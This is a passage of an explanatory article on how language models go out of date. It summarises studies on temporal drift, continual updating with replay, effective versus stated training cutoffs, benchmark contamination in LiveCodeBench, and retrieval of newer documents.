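The difference grew as the test months moved further from the training period. Harder months do not explain this, because both models were tested on the same articles. The size of the difference is weaker evidence of how fast each kind of text changes, since it is largest where the comparison model had the most recent data.

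The older models' performance declined most on proper nouns and numbers, and more on politics and sport than on lifestyle. For 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Lazaridou and colleagues also asked models who held various government posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the training cutoff moved back from 2019 towards 2012.

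A model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity than one with 287 million, but its disadvantage from lacking recent data grew just as fast over the two years. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data predicted the news better than the larger one trained without it. This is early evidence from two small models.

### Tasks that age at different rates

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight tasks. They kept the test period fixed and varied the period of the training data. For each period between training and test, F1 fell by an average of only 0.26 points when the model predicted the rating in a restaurant review, but by 7.72 points when it predicted a politician's party from a tweet. It fell by only 0.96 points when the model classified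 names in tweets as people, places or organisations, so the kind of text alone does not explain the difference.

The next table gives F1 scores for the party task. In two of the rows, GPT-2 first trained on unlabelled tweets from 2020.

| Labelled tweets | Unlabelled tweets | Test on 2015 | Test on 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2015 | 2020 | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| 2020 | None | 45.8 | 78.0 |
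| 2020 | 2020 | 44.2 | 78.3 |

With only two parties, a score of 48 is about what guessing would give. Some of the loss comes from label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. Some cues probably changed meaning too. Criticism of the president suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020.

Extra pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score by 2.4 points, while labelled tweets from that year raised it by almost 30. Extra pretraining helped more on a task about scientific terms, but almost all of the gain came from using scientific text, whatever its date. A model fine-tuned on abstracts from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Its score rose to 66.4 after extra pretraining on old scientific papers and to 66.8 after extra pretraining on recent ones.

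Training methods designed for distribution shift did not solve the problem either. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with 12 other methods on data that change over time, including satellite images and two collections of text. None was consistently better than ordinary training. On news headlines, ordinary training reached 79.4% accuracy for the training years and 70.4% for later years, when the best alternative reached 71.2%.

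The other text task was to predict a preprint's field from its title. Accuracy with ordinary training fell from 53.8% to 45.9%, while four methods that train on the years in chronological order reached 50.2% to 50.4%. One of the four was plain fine-tuning, so the gain probably came from giving the latest years more influence. IRM scored 35.8%, perhaps because a feature that worked equally well in every past year can be less useful than one that works now. The phrase "neural network attack", for instance, once indicated computer security and later increasingly machine learning.

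### Updating a model month by month

Developers can keep training a model on new text, but it may then forget what it learned from older text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the oldest snapshot, then updated it on each later one in order. They compared this with training a new model from scratch about every two years on all the snapshots available by then.

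To limit forgetting, they mixed old data into each update, which they call *replay*. If the update for month t uses B tokens (words or parts of words), the new month supplies αB of them, and each earlier month supplies

(1 − α) · B / (t − 1)

Giving every month an equal share means α = 1/t, so the hundredth month would supply only 1% of its own update. With α = 1/2, it supplies half, and each of the 99 earlier months supplies about 0.5%.

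The table shows how far the perplexity of models with 3 billion parameters was above that of a same-sized model trained on all the months together. The figures were calculated from the reported log-perplexities.

| Training | Tokens (billions) | Older months (%) | Current month (%) | Later months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, new data only | 440 | 8.5 | −1.1 | 15.6 |
| Monthly updates, half old data and gradually smaller training steps | 440 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
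| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 | −0.3 | 3.8 | 17.7 |

Updating with replay preserved older knowledge about as well as retraining did, with 2.6 times less computation. It did better than retraining on the current month because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. But every approach did much worse on later months, so a model still starts to become outdated as soon as the updates stop.

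These experiments also tested a larger difference in model size than the one tested in 2021. The retrained models' disadvantage on later months was 16.6% with 1 billion parameters and 17.7% with 3 billion. Tripling the size therefore did not reduce drift, although commercial models are far larger than either.

The best amount of old data depends on the subject. Replaying old data improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the documentation for NumPy, an older programming library. It worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers discuss tools that keep changing, and for PyTorch, a newer library. Much of the replayed text predates PyTorch. Even with replay, retraining from scratch was clearly better for NumPy. Li and colleagues measured these effects only by perplexity, because versions of the tests that scored accuracy were too noisy to interpret.

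### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model with a 2023 cutoff may reflect a subject mainly as it stood years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave the model the lowest perplexity.

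The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. Web snapshots contain many old copies of pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly. Models trained on the Pile, an older public collection, did match the date of their Wikipedia copy. The Pile's builders had included that copy three times, giving it more weight than stray older versions. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff became earlier.

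In comparisons of models with up to 65 billion parameters, model size did not change the effective cutoff. Adding web data can even make it earlier if most of the added pages are old. The effective cutoff only identifies the version of a text whose wording a model predicts best, so a model that best predicts the 2019 version of an article may still have learned some facts from 2022. A user who asks about current tax rules can't tell from the stated cutoff whether the answer reflects older or newer information.

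### Telling memorised tests from drift

Dated questions help separate contamination from drift, especially when evaluators compare models with different training cutoffs. Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems published before its cutoff and 40% of those published after it. Model B, whose training ended before any of the problems appeared, solves 45% of the earlier ones and 40% of the later ones. B's 5-point drop reflects harder problems or drift. If these affect both models equally, they account for 5 points of A's 20-point drop, and memorised problems are the likely explanation for the other 15.

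*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons possible by collecting 511 programming problems published on three competition sites between May 2023 and May 2024. On problems from one of the sites, LeetCode, a base model from the company DeepSeek solved about 60% of those from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its stated cutoff.

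Drift does not explain these drops well. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another of the sites, were fairly stable over time. Several other models also showed no comparable drop on the same months, although harder LeetCode problems would have affected them too. Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so the exact size of a monthly change is uncertain, but a fall from 60% to almost zero is too large to be mainly chance.

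Coding contests are good for detecting memorised answers but poor for measuring how quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date, because the correct solution to a programming puzzle rarely changes, unlike facts such as who holds a government post. The stable scores therefore do not show that these models are free of drift in general.

### Giving the model newer documents

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, search for current documents and put them in the prompt, as Kandpal and colleagues did for rare facts. A model can predict a word better once it has appeared in the prompt, even if the word was rare in its training data. The 2017 model of Lazaridou and colleagues had a perplexity of about 695 on the newly common words when they first appeared in an article. At the second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use, but was about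 2,700 if the first was too far back.

They also tested reading comprehension with 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, including the relevant article in each prompt. A model trained on news through 2008 and one trained on news through 2009 both reached an F1 score of 0.47. This is good evidence that a suitable document can make up for missing knowledge. But a search program may not always find the right article, and the models were much smaller than those of 2026.

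Most details in a news article are new to the model, so nothing it learned earlier conflicts with them. A document that contradicts a fact repeated thousands of times in the training data is a harder case, because the model might give the old answer even though the new one is in its prompt. Vo and colleagues found a similar failure with pictures, where models said a five-legged puma had four legs. Misreading a picture and ignoring a sentence may have different causes, but the result is still a reason to test retrieval on facts that have changed as well as on facts that are new.

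Search results may include old copies of a page, as web snapshots do. The system has to work out which version is current, and language models can be unreliable about dates. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) gives examples of correct answers with wrong dates. One model correctly answered that Cheoyongmu, a Korean dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list, but it dated the listing to December 2011 instead of November 2009, an error that a test checking only the answer would have missed.

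Retrieval is also less suited to cases where the task itself has changed. A model could get the current president's name from an up-to-date encyclopedia article, but Luu and colleagues' party classifier needed to learn how politicians of each party now write. Training it on recent labelled tweets helped far more than training it on recent unlabelled ones.
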